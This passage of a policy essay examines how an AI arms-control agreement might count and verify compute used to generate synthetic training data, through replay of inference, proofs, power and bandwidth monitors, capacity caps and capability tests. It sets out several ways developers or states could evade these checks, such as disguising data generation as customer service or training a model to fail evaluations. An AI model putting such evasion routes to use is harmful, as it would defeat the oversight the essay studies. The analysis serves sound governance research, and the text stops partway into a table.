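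The compute that generated public data is harder to count. The Commission sensibly exempts it, because the web is full of model-written text that developers cannot reliably identify. But the exemption lets a developer generate a corpus, publish it and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. A company might hesitate to give its rivals the data, but a government, or a company that already releases its models' weights, might not mind. An agreement could require developers to count the compute for any data they generated themselves, published or not, though they could still train on one another's published data without counting it.

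A different objection applies to conversations with customers, because the provider would have used that compute anyway. The recital in the AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and answering customers is not obviously one of them. But the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and none of its examples deals with old conversations. If these conversations did not count, a developer could generate training data by offering a free service and choosing the best answers, without using up any of its compute limit.

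If they did count, regulators would still need to decide which conversations the developer had discarded. Suppose a provider's 40-billion-parameter model writes a quadrillion tokens for customers, and the provider picks the best ten trillion for training. Counting only those ten trillion gives 8 × 10²³ FLOP, while counting all the tokens gives 8 × 10²⁵. A workable compromise would be to count every output that the developer's selection software examined. A provider that searched all quadrillion tokens for the best 1% would have to count them all, while a provider that kept a random sample would count only the sample. The rule would sometimes count compute that developers had used for other reasons, but the new model would have benefited from that compute.

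Data from before the agreement may have no records. The Commission faced a similar problem with models already on the market when its rules began to apply. It gave their developers two more years to comply. Developers who lack information about a model's training data must disclose and justify the gap, but they don't have to retrain the model. An arms-control agreement could be stricter. For instance, it could require each party to declare its existing corpora at the start and apply the default charge to anything undocumented. Parties would still have an incentive to generate as much data as possible before the count began.

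### The developer's own records

Inspectors can check declared training compute against the size of the student model and the length of its data. They can't check the selection ratio this way, because the kept corpus is the same length whether the developer generated one output or a hundred for each one kept. A developer who generated a hundred outputs for each one kept in the small corpus but declared ten would report 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 8.2 × 10²², and so avoid monitoring.

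Erben and colleagues suggest calculating training compute both from the number of parameters and tokens and from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. In a comparison of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Comparing the two results would easily expose a tenfold misstatement of the compute used for generation if the chips had done nothing else. But a provider could generate the data on the same chips that serve its customers. At the speed assumed earlier, ten thousand chips could perform the entire 8 × 10²² FLOP in 22 hours, and the work would look like a day of heavy customer use. Erben and colleagues accept that hardware totals cannot show which activity used the compute, and that developers cannot use the hardware method to measure closed models running on somebody else's machines.

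Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute and protect employees who report violations, as Erben and colleagues propose. Checking performance might work quite well here, since heavy selection is supposed to produce better models, but a developer could credit a good result to a better algorithm.

A less demanding option is to require developers to disclose which teacher they used, but not to calculate its compute. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that students below a training threshold can inherit a teacher's capability, and suggests provenance disclosure as the remedy. This would avoid arguments about discarded outputs, although it too relies on developers to report honestly. Even an unreliable count has an advantage over ignoring generation, because a false declaration breaks the agreement and a leaked document or a former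 employee could prove the violation years later. Under a limit on training alone, the same developer would have broken no rule by generating the data.

### When to charge the compute

An agreement could count the compute used to generate data when the developer generates it, when the first model trains on the data, or each time any model trains on it. The table uses the earlier example of ten student models with 16 billion active parameters that share one corpus.

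| | At generation | At first use | At every use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the charge | The developer that generates the data | The first model trained on it | Every model trained on it |
| Totals for the ten students | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP each, plus 8 × 10²⁴ on the developer's account | 9 × 10²⁴ for one, 9.6 × 10²³ for the other nine | 9 × 10²⁴ each |
| Data from before the agreement | Missed | Counted if declared | Counted if declared |
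| Old customer conversations | Missed unless the provider planned to reuse them | Counted | Counted |
| Easiest way round | Call the work customer service | Use up the charge on throwaway models | Pass the data off as human writing |

Counting compute when the data is generated lets inspectors use fresh records, and it suits an overall budget because it counts each operation once. But it requires the developer to know what an output is for when the model writes it, and it counts the compute even if nobody ever uses the data. To enforce it, inspectors would have to tell data generation from ordinary service as it happened, which is much of what this position was meant to avoid.

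If generation compute is counted only when the data is first used for training, the data's purpose is clear by then, but the rule is easy to exploit. The developer could divide the large corpus into ten parts and train a tiny model with a billion active parameters on each. Each tiny model's total, including generation, would be about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. The developer could then train the 16-billion-parameter student on the whole corpus without adding any generation compute to its total, because all of it would already have been counted. Training the ten throwaway models would take only 6 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than 1% of the compute used to generate the data.

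Counting the generation compute toward every model trained on the data prevents this and best suits a limit on individual models. The Commission's rule appears to work this way, since each developer must count the generation behind its own model's private data, even if another model has already learned from it. But the compute figures have to stay with the data for as long as anyone might train on it. A developer might mix two corpora, have another model rewrite the result and sell part of it to a company abroad. The buyer would then need to know how many outputs the original developer had thrown away, perhaps years earlier.

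## Third position: permit only inference that can be checked

Counting generation compute works only if developers report truthfully what their machines did. A stricter agreement would allow serving machines to run only registered models and would give inspectors the means to confirm this. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) uses "inference-only verification" to mean checking that monitored chips perform only inference from permitted models. Lui wants work on these checks to continue but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to them.

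Much of this position's appeal is that AI services could keep running while training stopped. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Owners could switch the data centres back on once the tools worked.

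The approach is central to Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In this scenario, published in July, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Plan A would verify inference first and training later. It would limit the bandwidth between racks of chips, record the traffic, replay a sample of it and periodically wipe the chips' memory. It would also make AI research public, so companies would have fewer secrets for an inspector to learn.

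Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, assumes much less openness in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which describes a system for rival states that would each steal the other's models if they could. Cankaya wants to fit it to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%.

### One request, from the cable to the replay

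Under a system like Cankaya's, the operator would register a model before using it to answer the earlier question about how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. To register the model, the operator would give the verifier a hash of the weights and of the code that runs them. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file.

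The question reaches the data centre through a cable fitted with a network tap, a simple device that copies passing traffic. The tap computes a hash of the question, and later of the answer, and sends the signed hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the text, so at this point the verifier knows that something passed along the cable but cannot read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes such taps for every cable in and out, and their records could also begin a custody trail for the text.

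Later, the verifier picks a few hashes at random, including this one. The operator must load the original question and answer into a secure group of computers with no outside connection. These computers first recompute the hash to check that the operator has not altered the record. They then run the registered model on the question, with the same random numbers that the server used to pick its tokens. If they get the same working and the same answer, 533, they report a match and nothing else. The text never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

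The verifier can replay a small sample because Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay in the agreement, so being caught once is costly. If the verifier replays a fraction p of all records and m of them are false, then:

- chance of missing every false record = (1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

If the verifier replays one record in 10,000, an operator with 30,000 false records has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, and one with 100,000 has about a 0.005% chance. If a developer had an undeclared model attempt a million programming tasks, the verifier would replay about a hundred of the attempts.

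Replay on this scale need not take much computing capacity. Replay computers with 1% of the data centre's capacity could check one record in a thousand, even if replaying an answer took ten times as much computing as generating it.

A mismatch does not prove cheating, though. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit, so a state can blame a malfunction for anything inspectors find. But if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice.

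### Getting exactly the same answer twice

Replay is most useful when the second computation matches the first to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the software or with how many requests it handles together. Many engineers therefore treat small differences between runs as noise. If a verifier accepts small unexplained differences, a cheating operator might exploit them.

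*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this noise is predictable. When the chip type, software versions, number format and division of work between chips were held fixed, two widely used inference programs gave identical results on repeated runs, even on different physical chips of the same type. The only relevant condition that kept changing during normal service was the batch size, the number of requests that a chip processes together, so an operator would need to record one extra whole number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which the order of addition depended on which part of the chip finished first.

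Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips. It predicted every bit of a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, so a verifier might not need the same chips as the operator.

Earlier methods forced the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of routines from 2025, twice the maximum that Cankaya's overview would allow for the whole system. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the routines behind its V4 model. If these results hold for the largest models, slowdown should no longer be a serious objection to exact replay. Maintenance may be a bigger objection, because providers update their software often and operators would have to register each new version. Major updates to the software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1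 to 5% in Cankaya's tests.

### Proofs in place of replay

Cankaya's backup plan would replace the secure computers with zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is data that shows a statement is true without revealing why. Here, the proof would show that a registered model turns a certain prompt into a certain answer, without revealing the model's weights.

These proofs have taken an extremely large amount of computation to produce. In one small test from 2026, proving that a model had produced a token took over a million times as long as producing it. But the operator only has to prove the outputs that the verifier picks. At a millionfold overhead, an operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove one token in a billion. If an undeclared model wrote the whole small corpus of ten billion tokens, the verifier would pick about ten of those tokens, and the chance that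 it picked none would again be about 0.005%.

That estimate is optimistic for long texts, because some systems must prove the whole preceding text again for every new token. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), recent systems avoid this by proving an entire generated sequence at once. Other work from autumn 2026 addresses model size and secrecy. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to hide the number of layers and the number format as well as the weights, and to let anyone check a proof on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve and mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use.

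A proof links an answer to a model, but it does not show what a particular chip was doing. *FlashProve-Next* aims to prove that the provider has a valid record of the computation, wherever it took place. *Seal, Then Sample* adds that someone must also translate the model correctly into the equations the proof covers, since a sound proof of the wrong equations would be worthless. Even with perfect proofs, a verifier would still need to know how the rest of the data centre's computing power was used.

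### Compartmentalization

Someone who replays a program still has to know whether that program is training or inference. Reading the code might settle it, but operators want to keep their code secret, and future training methods may not look like today's. Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a property that a verifier can check without reading the code. Work is compartmentalized if everything the machines send out can be divided into separate outputs of limited size, each of which a computer could reproduce from:

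- a fixed copy of the weights and code, to which the operator committed in advance
- an input below a set size
- an amount of compute below a set limit.

Ordinary inference has this property. Each chatbot answer depends on the fixed model and the conversation so far, not on the answers millions of other people got that day. Training lacks it because the final weights depend on all the training data and on a long chain of earlier updates. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to do so.

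One author estimates that a large run would exceed the limits on data or compute by a factor of a million or more. An input of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens, small by current standards, needs a million times as much data. Treating each training step as a separate output would not bring the run within the limits, because every step needs the current weights and other stored values from the step before. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or five to ten million times the size of the million-token input.

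The gap is smaller for the earlier small student, but still wide. Its ten billion training tokens would be about 20 gigabytes, 10,000 times the 2-megabyte input. A compute limit that let the 40-billion-parameter teacher write a million tokens would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, leaving out attention. Training the small student takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 24,000 times as much. On a monitored machine, compartmentalization would therefore rule out a training run that the MIRI draft does not require developers to report.

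The property also reveals very little about the operator. The verifier learns that the outputs are small, separate and reproducible, but does not have to learn what they contain. Nor does the property identify the model, so an agreement that allowed only certain models would still have to match the operator's fixed copy to a registered one.

### Accounting for the rest of the machines

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs: checking that declared uses of the chips comply with the rules, and ruling out undeclared uses. Replay checks the declared uses, but ruling out undeclared ones requires compute accounting.

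Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in a day, enough for the 40-billion-parameter teacher to generate about 1.1 trillion tokens. If the records accounted for only 95% of that compute, the other 5% would be 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than twice what training the small student takes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for over 95% of compute to be accounted for, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generation.

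That is difficult because a chip's useful speed depends on the model, the length of the text and how many requests arrive together. Erben and colleagues found an average difference between two estimates of training compute so large that a 5% gap could easily go unnoticed. Inspectors would therefore need much better measurements than researchers usually have.

Sensors outside the chips might help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU and fitted a statistical model to idle time and inference only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. This is better than Scher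 and Thiergart expected from outside measurements. But the model must be fitted to a trustworthy recording of permitted work, and a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without any warning.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate, monitors on ten thousand chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

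Bandwidth limits would make hidden training harder. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested them in July on two servers with two GPUs each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes or so sent by inference. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would have stopped the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Text and video generation stayed well below the limit, while image generation came close at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception for it. They found the method promising but say that their prototype lacks realism. The test also used only four GPUs, while a data centre can have tens of thousands.

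None of this is ready for an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect states could evade the checks on and around the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Still, work done in 2026 has removed some of the reasons for thinking verified inference would be too slow or too expensive.

### Where an output came from and what it is for

Now suppose the question about integers comes from a developer's data pipeline, which sends it to the same registered model. The taps hash the question and the answer. The verifier happens to select this record, and the secure computers again get 533, so they correctly report a match. Replaying every record would not reveal that the pipeline is generating training data, because none of the records is false.

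Compartmentalization gives the same result. At 5,000 tokens per example, the large corpus is two billion separate outputs. Each takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, 1/200 of the compute needed for a million-token answer. The bandwidth limit is no obstacle either. At two bytes per token, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, a single 1-megabyte-per-second link could carry the whole small corpus in under six hours.

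| What the serving machines do | Replay on the declared model | Compartmentalization | Bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a large model | No match | Exceeds the limits | Exceeds the limit |
| Write rollouts with changing, undeclared weights | No match | Exceeds the limits, since new weights count as input | Text passes, large weight updates do not |
| Answer customers with a declared model | Match | Within the limits | Within the limit |
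| Write training data with a declared model | Match | Within the limits | Within the limit |

The checks do constrain reinforcement learning, because they can catch rollouts from updated weights. A small update might not change the chosen tokens for a while, but it would change the model's internal values, which exact replay can also compare. A developer could lawfully generate one batch of attempts with the declared model, but would have to register the updated model before generating the next. A loop as long as AlphaGo Zero's would need about 1,160 registrations. Negotiators could slow such loops by limiting how often each developer may add a model to the list, or by requiring safety tests each time, as Cankaya suggests.

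For data from a fixed model, however, the checks show where the text came from but not what it will be used for. Cankaya describes the general problem, a permitted model put to a forbidden use, as the hardest violation to detect. The overview proposes recording enough about each piece of work that inspectors could later screen it for violations of almost any rule. This should help with some uses on Cankaya's list, such as fraud or weapons work, because the text itself often reveals them. But a correct solution to an arithmetic problem doesn't show whether a schoolchild will read it or a student model will be trained on it.

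Greater privacy makes this harder. Plan A's inspectors could see much of the work. Cankaya's secure computers could process the text but would disclose to the verifier only what both sides had agreed to. A proof of compartmentalization can be done without anyone reading the text. Of the three, it is the most attractive to states that want to keep secrets, but it reveals the least about what the outputs are for.

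### Limits on purpose

An agreement could require operators to state what each job is for and auditors to check the answers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to research, safety and customers. Dean and Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, describe the logs that such reports would need in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). The entry for each inference job would record the account that requested it, the model, the number of tokens and the time, and would include a field headed "Feeds into training?".

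Dean and Larsen would count generating or filtering data as work on capabilities. Customer conversations that a company trains on, or paraphrases and then trains on, would be a separate category, which accounts for 2% of compute in their illustrative report. Classifying compute by purpose comes closer than replay to addressing the main question. A developer that generated the large corpus and labelled it as customer service would be making a false statement, and Dean and Larsen want such statements to carry legal liability.

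The labels are harder to check than the outputs. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead auditors. They also suggest publishing a report every two weeks, but a report that was accurate when published could become wrong if the company later trained on old conversations. The agreement would have to make companies correct old entries, and auditors would have to check training files as well as serving logs.

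Privacy also limits the evidence. Some customers buy a service with zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or answers. For this traffic, Dean and Larsen would log the account and the number of tokens but no transcript. If the provider keeps its promise, it cannot train on the conversations, but the customer still has a copy and might train on it. Ending the exemption would let auditors read the text, but hospitals, law firms and others would lose the confidentiality they pay for. Companies would also have to show auditors the code, datasets and owners of their research jobs, which would reveal much of their research strategy.

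Cankaya's replay system requires the operator to store the original text of its traffic for as long as the verifier might ask for it. Every large provider would then hold a complete archive of prompts and answers, which would also be a very good source of training data. An agreement could put the archive under joint seal and have it deleted once the period for challenges had passed. A short period would protect customers and make reuse harder, but give inspectors less time to investigate suspicions that arose later.

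### Limits on destination and volume

An agreement could also control who receives the outputs. It might let a registered model send text to outside customers but restrict what it sends to the developer's own data pipelines. The taps are already on the right cables, and nobody would have to read the text. But the verifier would need to know who the customers were. That information is commercially sensitive, and disclosing it can be dangerous for people who use AI to discuss politics or their health.

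A complete ban on internal use would also be very disruptive, since it would cover the tools that Google's own software developers rely on. If the agreement exempted such tools, inspectors would again have to check purposes, this time to tell a programmer's request from a data pipeline's. Outside customers could also train on the text they received. The operator could promise to sell only to buyers who agreed not to train on it, but the taps record nothing after the text leaves the site.

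A limit on volume would intrude least on privacy, since it needs only a count of tokens, which compute accounting would supply anyway. But the limit would have to be below ten billion tokens per customer per month to stop any customer from collecting the small corpus in that time. The biggest companies use about a trillion a day, so this would cut their use roughly 3,000-fold. A limit high enough to leave their use unaffected would let each of them collect the large corpus in ten days. Negotiators could set different limits for different customers, but customers would have to justify a large allowance by saying what they needed the tokens for, and someone would have to verify their claims.

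## Fourth position: limit total capacity, or judge the finished model

Limits on purpose, destination or volume all require somebody to check what a developer or customer wants the text for. The fourth position assumes nobody can do this well enough for an agreement to depend on it. One version limits hardware, which leaves less computing power for every purpose, including data generation. The other lets developers make a model however they like but limits what the finished model can do.

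### Switching chips off and making fewer of them

The MIRI draft relies mainly on training thresholds, but it also has hardware clauses that fit the first version. Under Article VII, the coalition's technical body decides whether inspectors can verify what chips are doing. If inspectors cannot rule out prohibited activities, the owner must power the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The technical body can also limit chips' operations per second or memory bandwidth. Under Article VI, factories must stop making AI chips wherever inspectors cannot track production, and the Executive Council may cap annual production at a level that leaves room to replace old chips and expand modestly.

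Neither article mentions generated data. The production cap is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and quickly building superintelligence. The shutdowns are meant to stop prohibited activities, which do not include generating data. An inspector who suspected that a data centre was generating training data would therefore have no grounds to switch it off.

Negotiators could prohibit unapproved data generation, but the shutdown clause might then require the technical body to switch off almost every AI data centre, because inspectors cannot yet rule out that a chip serving customers is also producing training data.

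Scher and colleagues do not want a general shutdown, although they see an advantage in one. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. They doubt that the extra time is worth losing AI services, because they expect that inspectors could track chips and verify their use. But they are confident mainly about verifying training, and they admit that checking for permitted uses might become impossible if AI advances much further before an agreement begins.

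### What a capacity limit would cost

A milder agreement would keep data centres running with fewer or slower chips. At the speed assumed earlier, ten thousand chips running the 40-billion-parameter teacher continuously for a year would generate about 394 trillion tokens. If the operator secretly used 100 trillion of them for the large corpus, keeping one output in ten, customers would get the other 294 trillion. The table shows what happens when inspectors cut the data centre's capacity and the operator finishes the corpus before serving customers.

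| Capacity cut | Tokens written in a year | Left for customers after the corpus | Service lost if the operator cheats | Service lost if the operator is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 355 trillion | 255 trillion | 13% | 10% |
| 50% | 197 trillion | 97 trillion | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 99 trillion | None | 100% | 75% |

Even with the 75% cut, the corpus would be finished less than a week after the end of the year. If the operator kept every output, only a cut of more than 97% would prevent it from finishing the corpus within the year. No such limit could prevent the small corpus from being produced, since a single chip could generate it in about three months.

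These figures assume that every chip is busy with inference. Real data centres have quiet hours, and an agreement that stopped training would free the chips that companies now use for it. If training and research had taken half of a company's chips, a cap could remove that half without reducing service to customers. But all the serving capacity would remain, and a developer could use it to generate data.

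A limit on total capacity would leave more demand unmet as use grew. Google's monthly token total grew more than sixfold in the year to May 2026. If an agreement had frozen Google's capacity at the start of that year, and each chip had processed no more tokens than before, Google could have handled only 15% of its May 2026 traffic. Yet the large corpus would still have equalled only about fifteen hours of traffic at the frozen level.

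A complete shutdown of monitored data centres would stop large-scale generation there, but it would also end all the service they provide. It would not affect the clusters of up to 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. One such cluster would need about 16 years to write the large corpus, but sixteen working separately could write it in about a year. The draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, but machines writing different parts of a corpus don't need a network, because somebody could collect the files on a disk.

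### Slower research and less outside access

Supporters of capacity limits can reply that judging a limit by whether it stops a particular corpus is too narrow a test. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, including experiments on how to generate better data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a case for restricting research compute in particular. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

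Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Halving research compute while labour stayed the same would slow progress by about 27%. If AI systems did all the research and ran on the same chips, a cap that halved compute might also halve labour, and progress would then halve.

A cap on total capacity does not guarantee either result, because a company can cut service to its customers instead of research. If research used a quarter of the chips and inspectors halved the total, the company could continue all its research by cutting service by two-thirds. To prevent this, the agreement would need a separate limit on research, and inspectors would again have to judge what each job was for.

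Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that AI companies use to improve capabilities. They note that the simplest rule would count everything a company does, which would be easy to apply and hard to evade. They propose a narrower rule because it would let companies spend the remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. A strict capacity limit could therefore leave the public knowing less about AI while developers kept their best models for themselves.

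### Judging the model instead

The second version limits the finished model, which avoids lost service. A developer could generate any amount of data, even in secret, and would break the agreement only by producing a model above the limit. Inspectors would not have to reconstruct selection ratios or trace where a corpus came from.

Recent evidence about training compute strengthens the case for this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the New York and California laws. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

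Better data can have the same effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. The newer datasets came from broader web scraping and better filtering, so the experiment did not test generated text. It shows how much improvement from better data a compute limit can fail to capture, at least in small models. A capability test would measure the improvement whatever its source.

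Kaplan's figures also pose a problem for hardware limits. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten found that hidden clusters become much harder to detect below about 10,000. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute, including Plan A. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need.

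### What to measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so lower is better. Under his proposal, a company would cross each limit only after it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) responds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

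One reason is that loss misses whatever a model learns later. Anthropic compares finished models with the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across different benchmarks without assuming anything about their training compute. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
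|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a pre-training loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also miss a small corpus of generated data used in post-training, because post-training doesn't change the pre-training loss. An agreement meant to detect hidden generation would therefore have to require tests after post-training.

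Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers do not pay for a low loss. To lower a capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or deliberately mislead the testers. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. This would probably also increase the amount of generated data, in the form of rollouts.

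Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these measures concerns where training data came from. 机器之心's account mentions synthetic data only as one of the things developers still need large amounts of compute for, along with experiments and reinforcement learning.

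Anthropic would also keep compute thresholds. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulators to consider capabilities and the pace of AI-driven research as well as the size of a training run, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company has also proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. The two kinds of rule can be combined by using the compute threshold to decide which models inspectors test.

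Negotiators could limit how fast capabilities grow instead of setting a permanent ceiling. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not use reasoning. A limit of 6 points a year would cut the recent pace by more than half, but it would be hard to enforce over short periods because scores are imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score runs from 142.6 to 147.3, a range equal to four months of progress at the recent pace and more than nine months at the slower one. Generated data would not need a separate rule under such a limit, as long as inspectors tested every important model.

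### Getting access in time

Inspectors could easily miss the most important models if they tested only what companies released. The strongest public Claude model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the AECI. According to 机器之心, Anthropic also had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Companies can use such models for their own research, including to write training data, without selling them.

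Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit independent evaluators. Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). This should make hiding a model much harder, but outsiders may still have to take the evaluators' conclusions on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rival government would probably want its own inspectors to see that evidence.

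A government also has less reason than a company to avoid a low score. Kaplan's argument about gaming relies partly on the developer having customers, and a secret military model has none. Its owner could train it to fail the tests or never declare it.

Another problem with testing finished models is that the weights already exist, so somebody could copy or steal them before inspectors reach a decision. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body request checkpoints (saved versions of a model) during a monitored run. Kaplan supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for capabilities research, which would give evaluators more time.

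These measures work only for training that inspectors know about. A developer could pass every test with a large model, then take a copy to a small unmonitored cluster and train it on the small corpus within a week. Inspectors could require another test after any further training, but they would have to know it had happened. While a corpus sat unused, they would have no model to test, even if the corpus was good enough to take the next model over the limit.

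## How much capability generated data buys

Negotiators can limit training and ignore stored generated data if the next model would learn little of importance from it. But if the data adds a lot of capability, and developers can keep improving it by running more inference, they will still have a way to build better models under the limit.

How much generated data improves a model depends on the kind of data. A thousand reasoning traces can nearly double a model's score on a mathematics competition, while billions of tokens of rephrased web text bring modest gains. Most experiments change the amount of training along with the amount of generation, so it is hard to tell which produced the improvement.

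### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

The best-known early example came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained an existing model on problems with known answers and rewarded only correct results. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek trained further to produce the finished model, R1, then distilled R1 into several smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, learned from about 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning of its own. It scored 72.6% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1, according to figures collected in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

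Muennighoff's team wanted to know how few examples would be enough. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They removed faulty questions and those that either of two weaker models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly released model, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

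The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems solved to 15. It reached 56.7% when software made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Gemini scored 60.0%. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the examples averaged 5,058 tokens, so the training set had about five million tokens, 1/2,000 of the small corpus described earlier.

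Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many. Picking 1,000 at random, or only by length or variety, gave AIME scores around 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the well-chosen 1,000. DeepSeek's student scored 23 points higher with 800 times as many examples, but it also had a different teacher.

Later open datasets are much larger. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, report results for four generations of data, each used to train a model with 7 billion parameters:

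| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
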